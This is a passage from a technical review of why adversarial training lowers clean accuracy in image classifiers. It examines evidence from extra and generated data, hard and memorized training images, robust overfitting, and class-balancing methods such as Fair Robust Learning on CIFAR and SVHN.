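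The extra images for CIFAR-10 came from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which took 500,000 from 80 Million Tiny Images, the larger collection that includes CIFAR-10. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* reports clean accuracy for a wide ResNet with and without them. The comparison is fair because standard training also used the extra images.

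| Training method | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 only | Clean accuracy, with 500,000 more images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 96.4% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 91.8% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| *Accuracy cost of PGD (points)* | 7.9 | 4.6 |
| *Accuracy cost of TRADES (points)* | 11.2 | 6.7 |

Training on eleven times as many images removed about 40% of the loss in clean accuracy under both methods and raised robust accuracy by 8 to 13 points. This is good evidence for the view that there are too few examples, but part of the gain may come from imitating an accurate standard network rather than from seeing more photographs. Another method used the same photographs only to make the network's predictions stable, without the standard network's labels, and reached just 83.2% clean accuracy.

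### Generated images

Later work replaced collected photographs with images from diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) reports 66.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 100 million such images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) gives that network's clean accuracy as 88.74% and repeats the approach with a newer diffusion model. The next table shows how the 2023 results changed with the number of generated images, for one wide ResNet trained for 400 epochs with TRADES. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack.

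| Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.55% | 54.37% |
| 50,000 | 86.15% | 55.71% |
| 100,000 | 88.20% | 58.85% |
| 200,000 | 89.71% | 59.91% |
| 500,000 | 90.76% | 62.76% |
| 1 million | 91.13% | 63.35% |
| 5 million | 91.15% | 64.05% |
| 50 million | 91.24% | 64.53% |

Clean accuracy rose by 6.6 points with the first million generated images and then stopped rising. This plateau is partly due to the length of training. Each epoch used 50,000 images, so 400 epochs gave the network 20 million views, 16 million of them of generated images, and training never used most of the 50 million available. Training the same design for 2,400 epochs on 20 million generated images, with larger batches, raised clean accuracy to 92.44%. A larger network trained with 50 million generated images reached 93.25%.

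These gains are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the data view, because the diffusion model had learned only from CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images. Training a generator and then a classifier is one way of learning from those images, so a limit that applied to every algorithm would apply to this one too. Ordinary adversarial training must therefore have been well short of what its data allowed, and "too few examples" fits the results only if it means too few for the usual method.

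On TinyImageNet, generated images raised clean accuracy much more when the generator had been trained on additional photographs. Clean accuracy was 51.56% without generated images and 53.62% with a million images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet. With a million images from a generator trained on all of ImageNet, Wang and colleagues reached 65.19%.

### How far scale goes

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* took the recipe further. Its most robust network trained on 500 million samples and had 93.68% clean accuracy, along with the 73.71% robust accuracy mentioned earlier. A much smaller network had 93.11% and 71.59%. The paper fits the test loss of many networks with a formula that, for generated images as good as real ones, becomes

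$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. More data shrinks only the second term, and E remains however large the network and the dataset become. The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the paper's largest training run.

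Some of the remaining error comes from the invalid images described earlier. Based on the answers of three team members and GPT-4, the paper counts 727 such images among the 2,629 attacked images that its best network got wrong. More training data cannot fix those errors. But the formula describes a loss that combines clean and robust performance, so it does not show whether the drop in clean accuracy would also level off above zero.

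It is hard to say how much clean accuracy adversarial training still loses, because these studies do not pair their largest robust networks with standard networks trained on the same images. The loss would be 1.5 points compared with an ordinary standard wide ResNet, which has 95.2% clean accuracy, and about 6 points compared with the best standard classifiers, which are close to 100%. The recipe of Wang and colleagues was still the starting point for new work in 2026. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, published that year, calls it the state of the art and reports further improvements from also using the diffusion model's internal features.

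Network size may also matter. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that networks store more features than they have internal dimensions by letting the features overlap, and that attackers exploit this overlap. Adversarial training reduced the overlap in their small test models, which would leave a network able to store fewer features. Consistent with this, the best results above came from large networks. But Prach and Lampert trained robust networks that fitted CIFAR-10's training images almost perfectly under attack and still did badly on test images, so with 50,000 training images, capacity does not seem to be the first limit.

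### Which images should gain

Feldman proposed that each class is a mixture of common and rare subtypes. If so, a dataset of 50,000 images contains many subtypes with only a handful of examples. Xu and colleagues point out that learning these subtypes robustly is like learning from a tiny dataset. If the data view is right, rare subtypes should lose the most clean accuracy and gain the most from added data.

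Standard training also fails on subtypes it has never seen, so the accuracy loss should fall on subtypes that are common enough for standard training to learn but too rare for adversarial training. Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 subtypes, with the frequency of the i-th subtype proportional to 1/i. It allows a rough new calculation, assuming that standard training needs one example of a subtype and adversarial training needs ten. The figures use expected counts and ignore lucky guesses.

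| Training images | Images in subtypes learned by standard training | Images in subtypes learned by adversarial training | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 79% | 58% | 20 |
| 500,000 | 99% | 79% | 20 |
| 5 million | 100% | 99% | 1 |

The first tenfold increase in data helps standard and adversarial training equally, so the accuracy gap between them stays the same size but moves to rarer subtypes. The gap shrinks sharply only when standard training has no new subtypes left to learn. The requirement of ten examples is invented, but the pattern means that a gap that holds steady as data grow would not by itself refute the view that there are too few examples to learn robustly.

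Deer and horses offer a clearer test for whole classes. A standard network made 1.2 times as many errors on deer as on horses, and an adversarially trained one made 2.1 times as many. Enough data should bring the ratio back toward 1.2 if deer simply have more subtypes that are too rare to learn robustly, but the ratio would stay at 2.1 if more data reduced every class's errors by the same proportion. The clean accuracies above are averages over all classes, so they don't show which of these happens. Shah and colleagues found that cats stay weakest even in models trained with generated data, but their certified scores measure robustness, not clean accuracy. A direct test of the view would report clean accuracy for each row of the table from Wang and colleagues, broken down by class and by the memorization scores of the training images that each test image depends on.

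### Whether the added images include rare subtypes

The added images may include few rare examples. Wang and colleagues produced their set of one million by generating five million and keeping the 20% in each class that a standard network scored highest. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) samples at random instead, to avoid the bias this selection might introduce. The 500,000 unlabeled photographs, like Wang's images, were selected using a trained model's scores. Keeping only high-confidence images probably removes unusual ones, such as pictures of unusual cats, along with many that are mislabeled.

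Wang and colleagues used larger sets without selection, which should contain more unusual images. Clean accuracy was nearly the same, at 91.13% with the selected million and 91.15% with five million unselected images. This is only weak evidence that the unusual generated images add little, because the number of generated images and their share in each batch also changed.

Some generators also produce more varied images than others. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that images from BigGAN, an older kind of generator, lack diversity, while diffusion images lie closer to the test set. Of the three kinds of generated images it compared, only diffusion images prevented robust overfitting. The usual quality score, FID, compares generated and real images as whole collections, so a shortage of rare subtypes might hardly affect it.

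A generator whose training data includes only one photograph of an unusual kind of deer may produce no deer of that kind, or only near copies of the photograph. If so, generated images mostly add examples of subtypes that CIFAR-10 already covers well, and the 6.6 points of clean accuracy they restored came largely from fairly ordinary images. The amount of data would still be a major cause of the accuracy loss, but this would be evidence against the idea that the loss is mainly on the rarest images.

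## Are hard images left unlearned, or learned without benefit?

Sanyal and colleagues found hard training images that adversarially trained networks had failed to fit, and attributed part of the lost accuracy to that failure. Other researchers report that the network fits nearly every hard image, even under attack, but gains little from doing so or gets worse at classifying other images. Training should emphasize hard images more if networks are failing to learn useful ones, but less if fitting them does harm.

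Part of the disagreement is over what "learned" means. It can mean that a network gives a training image its listed label, or that it still does so when an attack perturbs the image. Neither guarantees that the network will classify similar new images correctly, which is what test accuracy measures.

### Fitted in training, missed in testing

In a study of memorization, Xu and colleagues trained a ResNet18 and a larger wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 with PGD for 200 epochs and tracked atypical training images, selected by their scores in standard training. By the end, both models classified almost all of these images correctly. Under attack, the ResNet18 still classified about 80% of them correctly, and the wide ResNet nearly 100%.

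Clean accuracy on atypical test images rose to about 40% as the networks fitted more of the atypical training images. Robust accuracy on those test images stayed near 10% throughout training, no matter how well the networks fitted the training images under attack. Memorizing a rare image therefore helps a network classify similar clean images, as Feldman's theory predicts, but does not make it robust to attacks on them.

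Whether a network seems to have skipped the hard images depends on when training stops. Xu and colleagues trained a ResNet18 for 160 epochs and compared two saved copies of it. The more robust copy came from around epoch 80, just after the first cut in the learning rate, and the copy with the highest clean accuracy came from the last epochs.

| CIFAR-100 test images | Clean, most robust copy | Clean, late copy | Robust, most robust copy | Robust, late copy |
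|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 90.6% | 88.3% | 59.0% | 51.0% |
| Atypical | 29.5% | 40.1% | 7.7% | 8.3% |
| All | 56.9% | 57.8% | 27.4% | 21.9% |

Late training raised clean accuracy on atypical images by 10.6 points but lowered it on typical ones by 2.3, for an overall gain of only 0.9 points. Researchers usually keep the most robust checkpoint, which does badly on atypical images. On the first 50 classes of TinyImageNet, attacked at a radius of 4/255, late training raised clean accuracy on typical images from 97.5% to 98.0%, so fitting atypical images does not always lower accuracy on typical ones.

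### Harm to typical images

To test directly whether atypical images do harm, Xu and colleagues built training sets from all the typical CIFAR-100 images plus none, a fifth or all of the atypical ones. A ResNet18 trained adversarially without atypical images had 92% clean accuracy and 52% robust accuracy on typical test images. Adding all the atypical images lowered these to 85% and 44%, even though the training set was much larger. In standard training, adding them slightly raised accuracy on typical images.

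The clean loss of 7 points is large for these images. The network trained on everything misclassified 15% of typical test images, so adversarial training can have lowered its accuracy there by at most 15 points. Leaving out the atypical training images recovered 7 of those points. If the experiment measures what it seems to, hard training images cause nearly half, and possibly more, of the accuracy lost on the easiest test images.

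Two features of the design may exaggerate the harm. The typical test set excludes every image that an atypical training image noticeably helps, so it can show damage but hardly any benefit. The training images are also selected by memorization score, regardless of class, so classes with many atypical images become rare when those images are left out. A network trained on the remaining images would favour the other classes, which probably supply most of the typical test images. The same imbalance had no effect under standard training, but Hu and colleagues showed that class sizes can matter much more to a robust classifier. On CIFAR-10, where just over 10% of images are atypical, the harm was smaller.

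Xu and colleagues offer an explanation close to the ambiguity view. Their example is a CIFAR-100 image of a plate that looks much like an apple. A standard network may fit this image through fragile details that don't affect how it classifies apples. An adversarially trained network relies more on visually meaningful features, so fitting the image may teach it to classify apple-like things as plates. Unlike the ambiguity view, this explanation doesn't require the perturbation to change what the image shows, because the clean plate already resembles an apple.

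Their supporting measurement is hard to interpret. As they added atypical images, the "cosine distance" between the network's internal features for different classes fell from 0.66 to 0.59, which they take to mean the classes moved closer together. But the formula they give is for cosine similarity, and a fall in similarity would mean the classes moved apart.

Their remedy gives less weight to atypical images that the network confidently assigns to a wrong class. The weight is $e^{-\alpha q}$, where q is the highest probability the network gives to any wrong class. With α = 1, an atypical image of a plate that the network classifies as an apple with 80% probability counts 45% as much as a normal image. The method also keeps the features of typical images from different classes apart. Together, the two changes raised clean accuracy to 59.5%, compared with 57.8% for the late PGD copy. This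 gain of 1.7 points is small compared with the roughly 20 points that Ahn's network lost on the same dataset.

### Training on hard images alone

Lee and colleagues report the largest contrast between easy and hard images in their work on regularizing hard examples. They trained wide ResNets on only the 10,000 easiest or only the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images and measured clean accuracy on the whole test set.

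| Training radius | Clean accuracy, 10,000 easiest | Clean accuracy, 10,000 hardest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 78.46% | 77.60% |
| 2/255 | 75.66% | 45.47% |
| 4/255 | 69.65% | 32.17% |
| 8/255 | 61.63% | 19.92% |

With standard training, models learned almost as much from the hard images as from the easy ones. At a quarter of the usual perturbation radius, adversarial training lost 32 points on the hard set and 3 on the easy set. At the full radius, adversarial training on the hard set gave a robust accuracy of 8.68%, below the 10% expected from guessing.

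Standard training does well on the hard images, so they must contain plenty of useful information. The steep fall at small radii suggests that much of this information lies in fragile patterns, which supports the feature view. A standard network could hardly reach 77.6% from a set full of wrong labels, which is strong evidence that they are not the main problem. But accuracy with the easy images still fell 17 points at the full radius, so hard images cannot account for the whole loss. In *Data Quality Matters*, by contrast, networks trained on the highest-ranked 10% had comparable clean accuracy under standard and adversarial training.

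Part of the contrast in the table may come from how Lee and colleagues selected the "hardest" images. In two related experiments, they ranked images separately for standard and adversarial training, using each network's own errors on clean images. If they did the same here, the two methods trained on different sets of images.

The uneven mix of classes in the hard set could also hurt adversarial training specifically. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by taking the 1,000 hardest images from each CIFAR-10 class. PGD training still failed on these images, while standard training did not fail on its own hardest images, so class imbalance is not the main cause. However, Liu and colleagues also ranked images separately for each training method. Using one ranking from standard training for both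 methods would show whether adversarial training fails on images that are hard for reasons unrelated to adversarial training.

### Removing and relabeling hard images

The experiments on hard images alone exaggerate the problem, which is milder when easy images are present. Lee and colleagues also changed the full CIFAR-10 training set in two experiments, each with its own baseline. Robust accuracy in the table is accuracy against an adaptive version of AutoAttack.

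| Experiment | Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | All | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| First | 10,000 easiest removed | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| First | 10,000 hardest removed | 84.70% | 53.36% |
| Second | All | 86.82% | 46.07% |
| Second | 5,000 hardest removed | 85.99% | 48.81% |
| Second | 5,000 hardest given random labels | 82.31% | 45.67% |

Removing the 10,000 hardest images lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points, while removing the 10,000 easiest made no difference. The hard images therefore help clean accuracy overall, even if they make the model worse at classifying typical images. This is evidence against the idea that adversarial training loses clean accuracy mainly because of harm from hard images, at least at this radius and on this dataset.

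Replacing the correct labels of the 5,000 hardest images with random ones lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 points but robust accuracy by only 0.4. The network evidently learned something from the correct labels that helped it classify clean images, but they helped robust accuracy hardly more than random labels did.

The gain in robustness from removing hard images is less certain. In a TRADES experiment, removing the hardest 10% of images raised robust accuracy from 54.08% to 54.64%. When Lee and colleagues removed the same number from every class, it reached only 54.22%. Choosing the images by C-scores from a standard network gave 54.25% without class balancing and 53.97% with it. Much of the small gain may therefore come from changing the mix of classes or from using a ranking tied to adversarial training. The gain also depends on the radius, since removing the hardest 10% under PGD training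 at 2/255 lowered robust accuracy from 83.04% to 82.70%.

### A model of memorized images

Lee and colleagues explain these results by extending the model by Tsipras and colleagues. Each image has a robust feature x₀, many non-robust features, and a memorization feature x_mem, which stands for details that identify particular training images. The label y is +1 or −1, and every feature that is present has a standard deviation of 1.

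| Feature | Mean, ordinary images | Mean, hard images |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, x₀ | ηy | absent (0) |
| Non-robust | βηy | βηy |
| Memorization, x_mem | absent (0) | ηy in training, βηy on new images |

The attack radius ε lies between βη and η, so an attack can reverse the average direction of a non-robust feature but not of a robust one. The memorization feature looks robust during training, because its mean is then η, but behaves like a non-robust feature on new images. Adversarial training on m ordinary and n hard images gives the non-robust features no weight and divides the rest between the other two:

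$$w_0=\frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}\qquad\qquad w_{\text{mem}}=\frac{n}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}$$

The classifier adds the weighted features and a constant b, and predicts the class from the sign of the total. Their Theorem 6 shows that clean and robust accuracy both fall on new ordinary images as n grows. Theorem 7 shows that clean accuracy rises on new hard images while robust accuracy falls.

A new calculation with η = 2, βη = 0.5, ε = 1 and b = 0.5 shows how large these effects can be.

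| Share of hard images in training | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, robust | Hard, clean | Hard, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.3% | 81.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 20% | 96.3% | 81.1% | 52.7% | 47.3% |
| 50% | 94.9% | 78.6% | 65.2% | 34.8% |

Hard images help the network classify other hard images, but they also give the attacker a feature to reverse. This matches what happened when Lee and colleagues removed hard images from CIFAR-10. They also derive an approximate condition under which hard images raise overall clean accuracy, n³ ≤ βm³. With these numbers, the condition holds until hard images make up about 39% of the training set.

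The harm to ordinary images in Theorem 6 is less well supported. The proof requires b to differ from zero, but there is no reason for a classifier to favour either of two equally common, mirror-image classes. If b is zero, clean accuracy on ordinary images is 97.7% in this example, however many hard images the training set contains. Ordinary images lack the memorization feature, so learning it cannot cause errors on them, as learning the plate might cause errors on apples. The model therefore does not explain the 7-point loss that Xu and colleagues measured.

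The model also presupposes the feature view, because it assumes that hard images lack robust features. To support this assumption, Lee and colleagues tested networks on the 5,000 hardest images. Robust accuracy on these images was 100% when they were in the training set and 0% when they were not. The 0% result is partly circular, because the ranking selects images that adversarially trained networks keep getting wrong. The 100% result is more informative, because it shows that the network can fit even these images under attack.

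### Softer labels for harder images

Since removing hard images lowers clean accuracy, Lee and colleagues keep them and soften their labels in proportion to their difficulty. They scale each image's error count to a value s between 0 for the easiest image and 1 for the hardest. From epoch 90, the training label gives the correct class a probability of

$$1-(1-\lambda)\,s$$

and divides the rest equally among the other classes. On CIFAR-10 they set λ to 0.5, so the hardest image gets a label that is only 50% certain, and the average over all images is about 90%.

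Softening every label equally, with the same average softening as this method, raised robust accuracy only from 51.80% to 51.99%. This method raised it by about 2 points, so the choice of labels to soften matters. Mildly softening the labels on hard images (λ = 0.9) raised clean accuracy from 87.19% to 87.73%, while extreme softening (λ = 0.1) lowered it to 85.20%. Firm labels on hard images thus seem to lower clean accuracy by at most about half a point on CIFAR-10. The gain was larger for TRADES on CIFAR-100, from 60.78% to 63.32%, but uniform softening produced most of it, reaching 62.43%.

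### Whether networks have room to memorize

A network might leave hard images unlearned because it lacks the capacity to fit them under attack. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested this by giving every CIFAR-10 training image a random label. With random labels, learning one image's label doesn't help the network predict another's, so it has to memorize each one.

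A wide ResNet trained with TRADES reached nearly 100% accuracy on these labels, both on clean images and under attack at 8/255. The same network trained with PGD failed to fit them at all, and changing the architecture, the optimizer or the number of attack steps did not help. Both methods fitted almost all of the true labels. The network therefore had enough capacity, and the failure came from the training method.

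PGD training fails here because a small change in the network's parameters can change the attack's direction, so the network trains on a different perturbed image and the gradient of the loss changes abruptly. Dong, Xu and colleagues prove that the difference between the gradients at two parameter settings can exceed the difference for clean images by up to 2εK, where K measures how sensitive the gradient is to changes in the image. TRADES avoids the problem by fitting the clean images first. When the researchers started PGD training with the clean loss and gradually shifted to the attacked images, it also fitted the random labels.

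This weakens the case for a fixed limit on memorization. A network that can memorize 50,000 random labels could also memorize the mislabeled images that went unfitted in Sanyal and colleagues' experiments. But entirely random labels are an extreme case, and a network's ability to fit them doesn't show what it will do with real labels in an ordinary training run.

### What happens when networks fit them late

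In ordinary adversarial training, networks fit the hard images last. Liu and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 training set into ten groups by average loss under attack and tracked each group. Loss fell first on the easiest group. Late in training, it fell fastest on the hardest groups, while robust test error rose. Lee and colleagues also found that a PGD-trained network's test accuracy started to fall just as its accuracy on hard training images began to rise.

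This is robust overfitting. Its timing alone doesn't show that hard images cause it, but training on subsets gives better evidence. When Liu and colleagues trained on the 10,000 easiest images, robust accuracy did not fall late in training. It fell with 10,000 random images, and fell more with the 10,000 hardest. Adding harder images to an easy set still improved robustness, but only if they stopped training early.

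Fitting hard images under attack may require a function that changes very steeply between nearby images. Liu and colleagues estimated an upper limit on how fast each network's output can change. At a radius of 8/255, the limit was 39 times as high after training on the hardest images as after training on the easiest, and at 2/255 it was 12 times as high. These limits are loose and don't measure steepness directly.

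They also prove that, for a linear classifier, training on harder images increases robust error, and that this increase grows with the perturbation radius. In that model, adversarial and standard training produce the same decision boundary. The theorem can therefore explain why easy and hard training sets lead to different robustness, but not why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy.

Dong, Xu and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to labels that are too certain for images near the decision boundary, much as the ambiguity view does. As evidence, they found no robust overfitting at small perturbation radii, and the images with the highest loss were largely the same in two separately trained networks. But clean accuracy often moves in the opposite direction from robust accuracy (measured under AutoAttack), as their ResNet-18 results show.

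| Dataset and method | Clean, most robust epoch | Clean, last epoch | Robust, most robust epoch | Robust, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 83.75% | 84.82% | 47.74% | 41.84% |
| SVHN, PGD | 89.00% | 90.55% | 46.61% | 38.24% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 57.98% | 56.32% | 24.61% | 23.40% |

In both PGD runs, the network lost 6 to 8 points of robust accuracy while gaining 1 to 1.5 points of clean accuracy. The proposed remedy, which discourages predictions from moving far from their average over earlier epochs, largely prevented the loss of robustness on CIFAR-10 but lowered clean accuracy to 82.79% at the last epoch. Evidence that memorizing hard images causes robust overfitting therefore does not show that it causes the loss of clean accuracy.

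### Whether failures are "better learned"

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, go further and argue that adversarial training learns hard images too well. They measured how much perturbing an image changed a network's logits, the raw class scores that it converts into probabilities. In a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, random noise changed the logits more for test images that the network then misclassified than for those it got right. After PGD training, a PGD attack changed the logits less for the misclassified images than for the others.

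They interpret the small change as a sign that the network has learned these images better than the others. This is an unusual meaning of "learned" because it does not depend on the label. A network that gave every image the same scores would show no change, so it would count as having learned perfectly. A small change can also reverse a weak prediction. If the correct class leads by 3 and an attack reduces the lead by 2, the prediction stays correct, but if it leads by only 0.5, a reduction of 1 reverses it.

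The failures also include images that the network misclassified before the attack. Wang and Liu report 82.92% clean accuracy and 50.61% accuracy under attack for a PGD-trained network of this type, so about a third of its failures were probably wrong from the start. The result is therefore consistent with the claim that hard images go unlearned. It also suggests that making predictions on the failed images even more stable would not correct them, because the decision boundary is in the wrong place or too close. This fits the arguments about misplaced boundaries better than the idea that the network has too much of the right knowledge.

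Their remedy adds a training term that encourages the logits to change at a constant rate along the path from a clean image to its attacked version. Added to PGD training, it raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.20% on CIFAR-10 and from 56.56% to 58.22% on CIFAR-100. Added to another method, MART, it lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 77.93% to 75.44%. The term applies to every training image, so even the gains do not show that overlearning hard images caused the lost accuracy.

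### Training length, capacity and radius

Much of the conflict disappears when we compare networks at the same stage of training. Many hard images are still unlearned at the most robust epoch, but if training continues, a ResNet18 can correctly classify over 99% of CIFAR-100's clean training images and only 57% of the test images. The nearly constant gap between training and test accuracy that Sanyal and colleagues found cannot hold for such a network.

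Failure to fit training images seems to explain about a tenth of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Training past the most robust epoch recovered 1.1 points in the runs by Dong, Xu and colleagues, and some of that may come from the lower learning rate. A similar network lost 10.4 points in the class-by-class comparison. The share could be larger if a network gains much less accuracy from images it fits late than from those it fits early.

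More capacity helps a network fit hard training images but does little to improve its accuracy on hard test images. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, the wide ResNet fitted nearly all the atypical training images under attack, compared with about 80% for the ResNet18, but both had similar accuracy on atypical test images. The data view would predict this for subtypes with only one or a few examples, since a larger network does not add examples.

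How much a network can learn from a hard image depends on the perturbation radius. When networks were trained only on hard images, clean accuracy had already fallen by 32 points at a radius of 2/255. At that radius, removing hard images from the full set no longer improved robustness. Robust overfitting is also absent or mild at small radii. Useful information therefore starts to be lost at radii too small for memorization to do much visible damage, which favours the feature and data views over any account that relies on harm from memorized labels. The harm to typical CIFAR-100 images remains the best evidence for the ambiguity view, and repeating that experiment with balanced classes would show how much of the 7 points is real.

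## Does evening out accuracy between classes lower the total cost?

Giving the weak classes more weight in training should recover some of the accuracy lost to adversarial training if the loss happens because the method handles those classes poorly. If the average loss has a separate cause, the extra weight should only move errors from one class to another.

In the class-by-class comparison on CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the average clean error by 10.4 points. About 6.8 of those points would disappear if cats, dogs, birds and deer could reach the 9.4% average error of the other six classes without raising the error on those six.

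Average accuracy can also change for reasons unrelated to balance. A method that weakens robustness will usually raise clean accuracy, and extra training may raise it too. The fairest test balances the classes in both standard and adversarial training, so that the two stay comparable.

### A loss with two causes

In an appendix, Xu and colleagues extend their two-class theorem to the case where both classes get worse, as on CIFAR-10. They add non-robust features, which the robust classifier has to give up, and prove that clean error rises more in the class with the larger spread.

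A new calculation shows the effect of evening out the classes in such a case. It uses the features from the earlier example by Hu and colleagues but raises one class's standard deviation from 1 to √2. The robust classifier keeps 4 robust features and drops 48 non-robust ones, as in that example. The last row gives the results after moving the robust classifier's cutoff until both classes have the same clean error.

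| Classifier | Clean error, hard class | Clean error, easy class | Average clean error | Average error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.05% | 0.04% | 0.05% | 82% |
| Robust | 12.0% | 1.0% | 6.5% | 32.8% |
| Robust, classes evened out | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 35.7% |

Moving the cutoff closes the accuracy gap between classes completely but recovers only 1.6 of the 6.4 points of lost clean accuracy. It also raises the average error under attack by 2.9 points. The rest of the loss comes from the missing features, which moving the cutoff can't restore.

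### Fair Robust Learning

Xu and colleagues also proposed a remedy, Fair Robust Learning (FRL). It minimizes the average robust error while keeping each class's errors close to the average:

$$\mathcal R_{\text{nat}}(f,i)-\mathcal R_{\text{nat}}(f)\le\tau_1\qquad\qquad \mathcal R_{\text{bdy}}(f,i)-\mathcal R_{\text{bdy}}(f)\le\tau_2$$

The left-hand constraint limits the clean error of class i, and the right-hand one limits its boundary error, meaning correct answers that an attack can change. Xu and colleagues set both allowances to 5 or 7 points. With an average clean error of 15.5% and an allowance of 5 points, no class may have a clean error above 20.5%.

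Training starts from a network that has already gone through adversarial training. Xu and colleagues set aside 300 training images per class for validation and use them to measure each class's errors. Every constraint has a multiplier φ, which starts at zero and changes after each measurement:

$$\varphi_i\leftarrow\varphi_i+\alpha\,\big(\mathcal R(f,i)-\mathcal R(f)-\tau\big)$$

After each round of training, a class that exceeds its allowance gets a larger multiplier, and therefore more weight in the next round. The multiplier shrinks again once the class is within its allowance.

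Reweighting works well for clean errors but poorly for boundary errors. When Xu and colleagues gave the boundary error on deer up to 4.5 times its usual weight, that error fell but the clean error on deer rose. This is probably because the boundary term, borrowed from TRADES, rewards stable predictions whether or not they are correct.

They therefore offer another way to reduce a class's boundary error, which is to train that class at a larger radius:

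$$\varepsilon_i\leftarrow\varepsilon_i\,\exp\!\big(\alpha\,(\mathcal R_{\text{bdy}}(f,i)-\tau_2)\big)$$

The radius is capped at 16/255. For the deer class, a larger radius reduced the boundary error without raising the clean error, although larger radii hurt the worst class in the earlier ten-class experiment with PGD training.

The table shows results for a PreAct-ResNet18 with an allowance of 5 points. "Simple reweighting" is an older method that gives more weight to the class with the highest robust error.

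| Dataset | Method | Average clean error | Worst-class clean error | Average robust error | Worst-class robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 15.5% | 33.8% | 56.4% | 82.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Simple reweighting | 19.2% | 28.3% | 58.2% | 80.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | FRL, reweighting | 16.0% | 22.5% | 57.6% | 73.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | FRL, larger radii | 16.9% | 24.9% | 51.9% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | FRL, both | 17.0% | 26.8% | 52.7% | 69.5% |
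| SVHN | PGD | 9.4% | 19.8% | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| SVHN | Simple reweighting | 8.8% | 17.4% | 48.2% | 72.1% |
| SVHN | FRL, reweighting | 7.9% | 13.3% | 46.1% | 69.7% |
| SVHN | FRL, larger radii | 9.2% | 17.4% | 48.9% | 67.0% |
| SVHN | FRL, both | 7.7% | 12.8% | 43.9% | 64.0% |

On CIFAR-10, reweighting cut the worst class's clean error from 33.8% to 22.5% but raised the average across all ten classes from 15.5% to 16.0%. If the same class was worst both times, error on the other nine rose by an average of about 1.8 points.

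SVHN gave the opposite result. Combining reweighting with larger radii lowered the worst digit's clean error from 19.8% to 12.8% and the average clean error from 9.4% to 7.7%. Robust error fell too, so the gain in clean accuracy did not come from a loss of robustness. Xu and colleagues suggest that the average improved because the worst digit improved so much.

### Did balancing cause the gain on SVHN?

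If all ten digits count equally, a 7-point improvement on one of them lowers the average error by about 0.7 points. The average error fell by 1.7 points, so other digits probably improved as well, which looks more like a general improvement in the network than a gain in fairness.

One possible reason is that FRL may have had more training than the methods it was compared with. FRL continues training a finished network at a low learning rate, while Xu and colleagues report the original performance of PGD and TRADES and mention no matching extra training for them. In the earlier experiment on robust overfitting, however, longer training on SVHN raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy, so extra training alone may not explain a gain in both.

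The gain was also much smaller on a wide ResNet. Reweighting lowered the average clean error on SVHN only from 8.1% to 7.8%, and combining it with larger radii raised the error to 8.4%. The worst digit still improved by more than 3 points in both cases.

The strongest reason for doubt comes from Zhi and colleagues, who trained a ResNet-18 on SVHN with ordinary adversarial training. Its clean error was 7.26% on average and 12.80% on the worst digit. Without any balancing, it matched FRL's best result on the worst digit and had a lower average error. Zhi and colleagues started SVHN training at a learning rate of 0.01, while Xu and colleagues used 0.1, so the PGD network that FRL improved on may have been poorly trained.

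In *DAFA*, Lee and colleagues tested how training affects the comparison between FRL and TRADES on CIFAR-10. When they used FRL to fine-tune an already trained network, as its inventors do, it reached 82.97% average clean accuracy, compared with 81.90% for TRADES in the same set-up. Robust accuracy fell from 48.80% to 44.68%. With the same training schedule and network for both methods, FRL's average clean accuracy was 80.72% and TRADES's was 82.04%. FRL's advantage on the worst class hardly changed, at 6 to 7 points, so FRL does narrow the gap between classes, but it doesn't raise average clean accuracy when the training is matched.

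### Balancing standard training as well

Benz and colleagues applied the same balancing to standard and adversarial training. After every epoch, they raised a class's weight in the loss by 0.05 if its accuracy was below the average and lowered it by 0.05 if it was above. A follow-up by Benz, Zhang and colleagues, *Trade-off Between Accuracy, Robustness, and Fairness of Deep Classifiers*, changed the weights in smaller steps and measured each class's accuracy on held-out images. The last column below is a new calculation.

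| Network and experiment | Class weighting | Clean accuracy, standard | Clean accuracy, adversarial | Accuracy cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet56, original | No | 92.9% | 78.9% | 14.0 |
| ResNet56, original | Yes | 91.1% | 75.0% | 16.1 |
| ResNet56, follow-up | No | 92.8% | 79.8% | 13.0 |
| ResNet56, follow-up | Yes | 90.3% | 76.5% | 13.8 |
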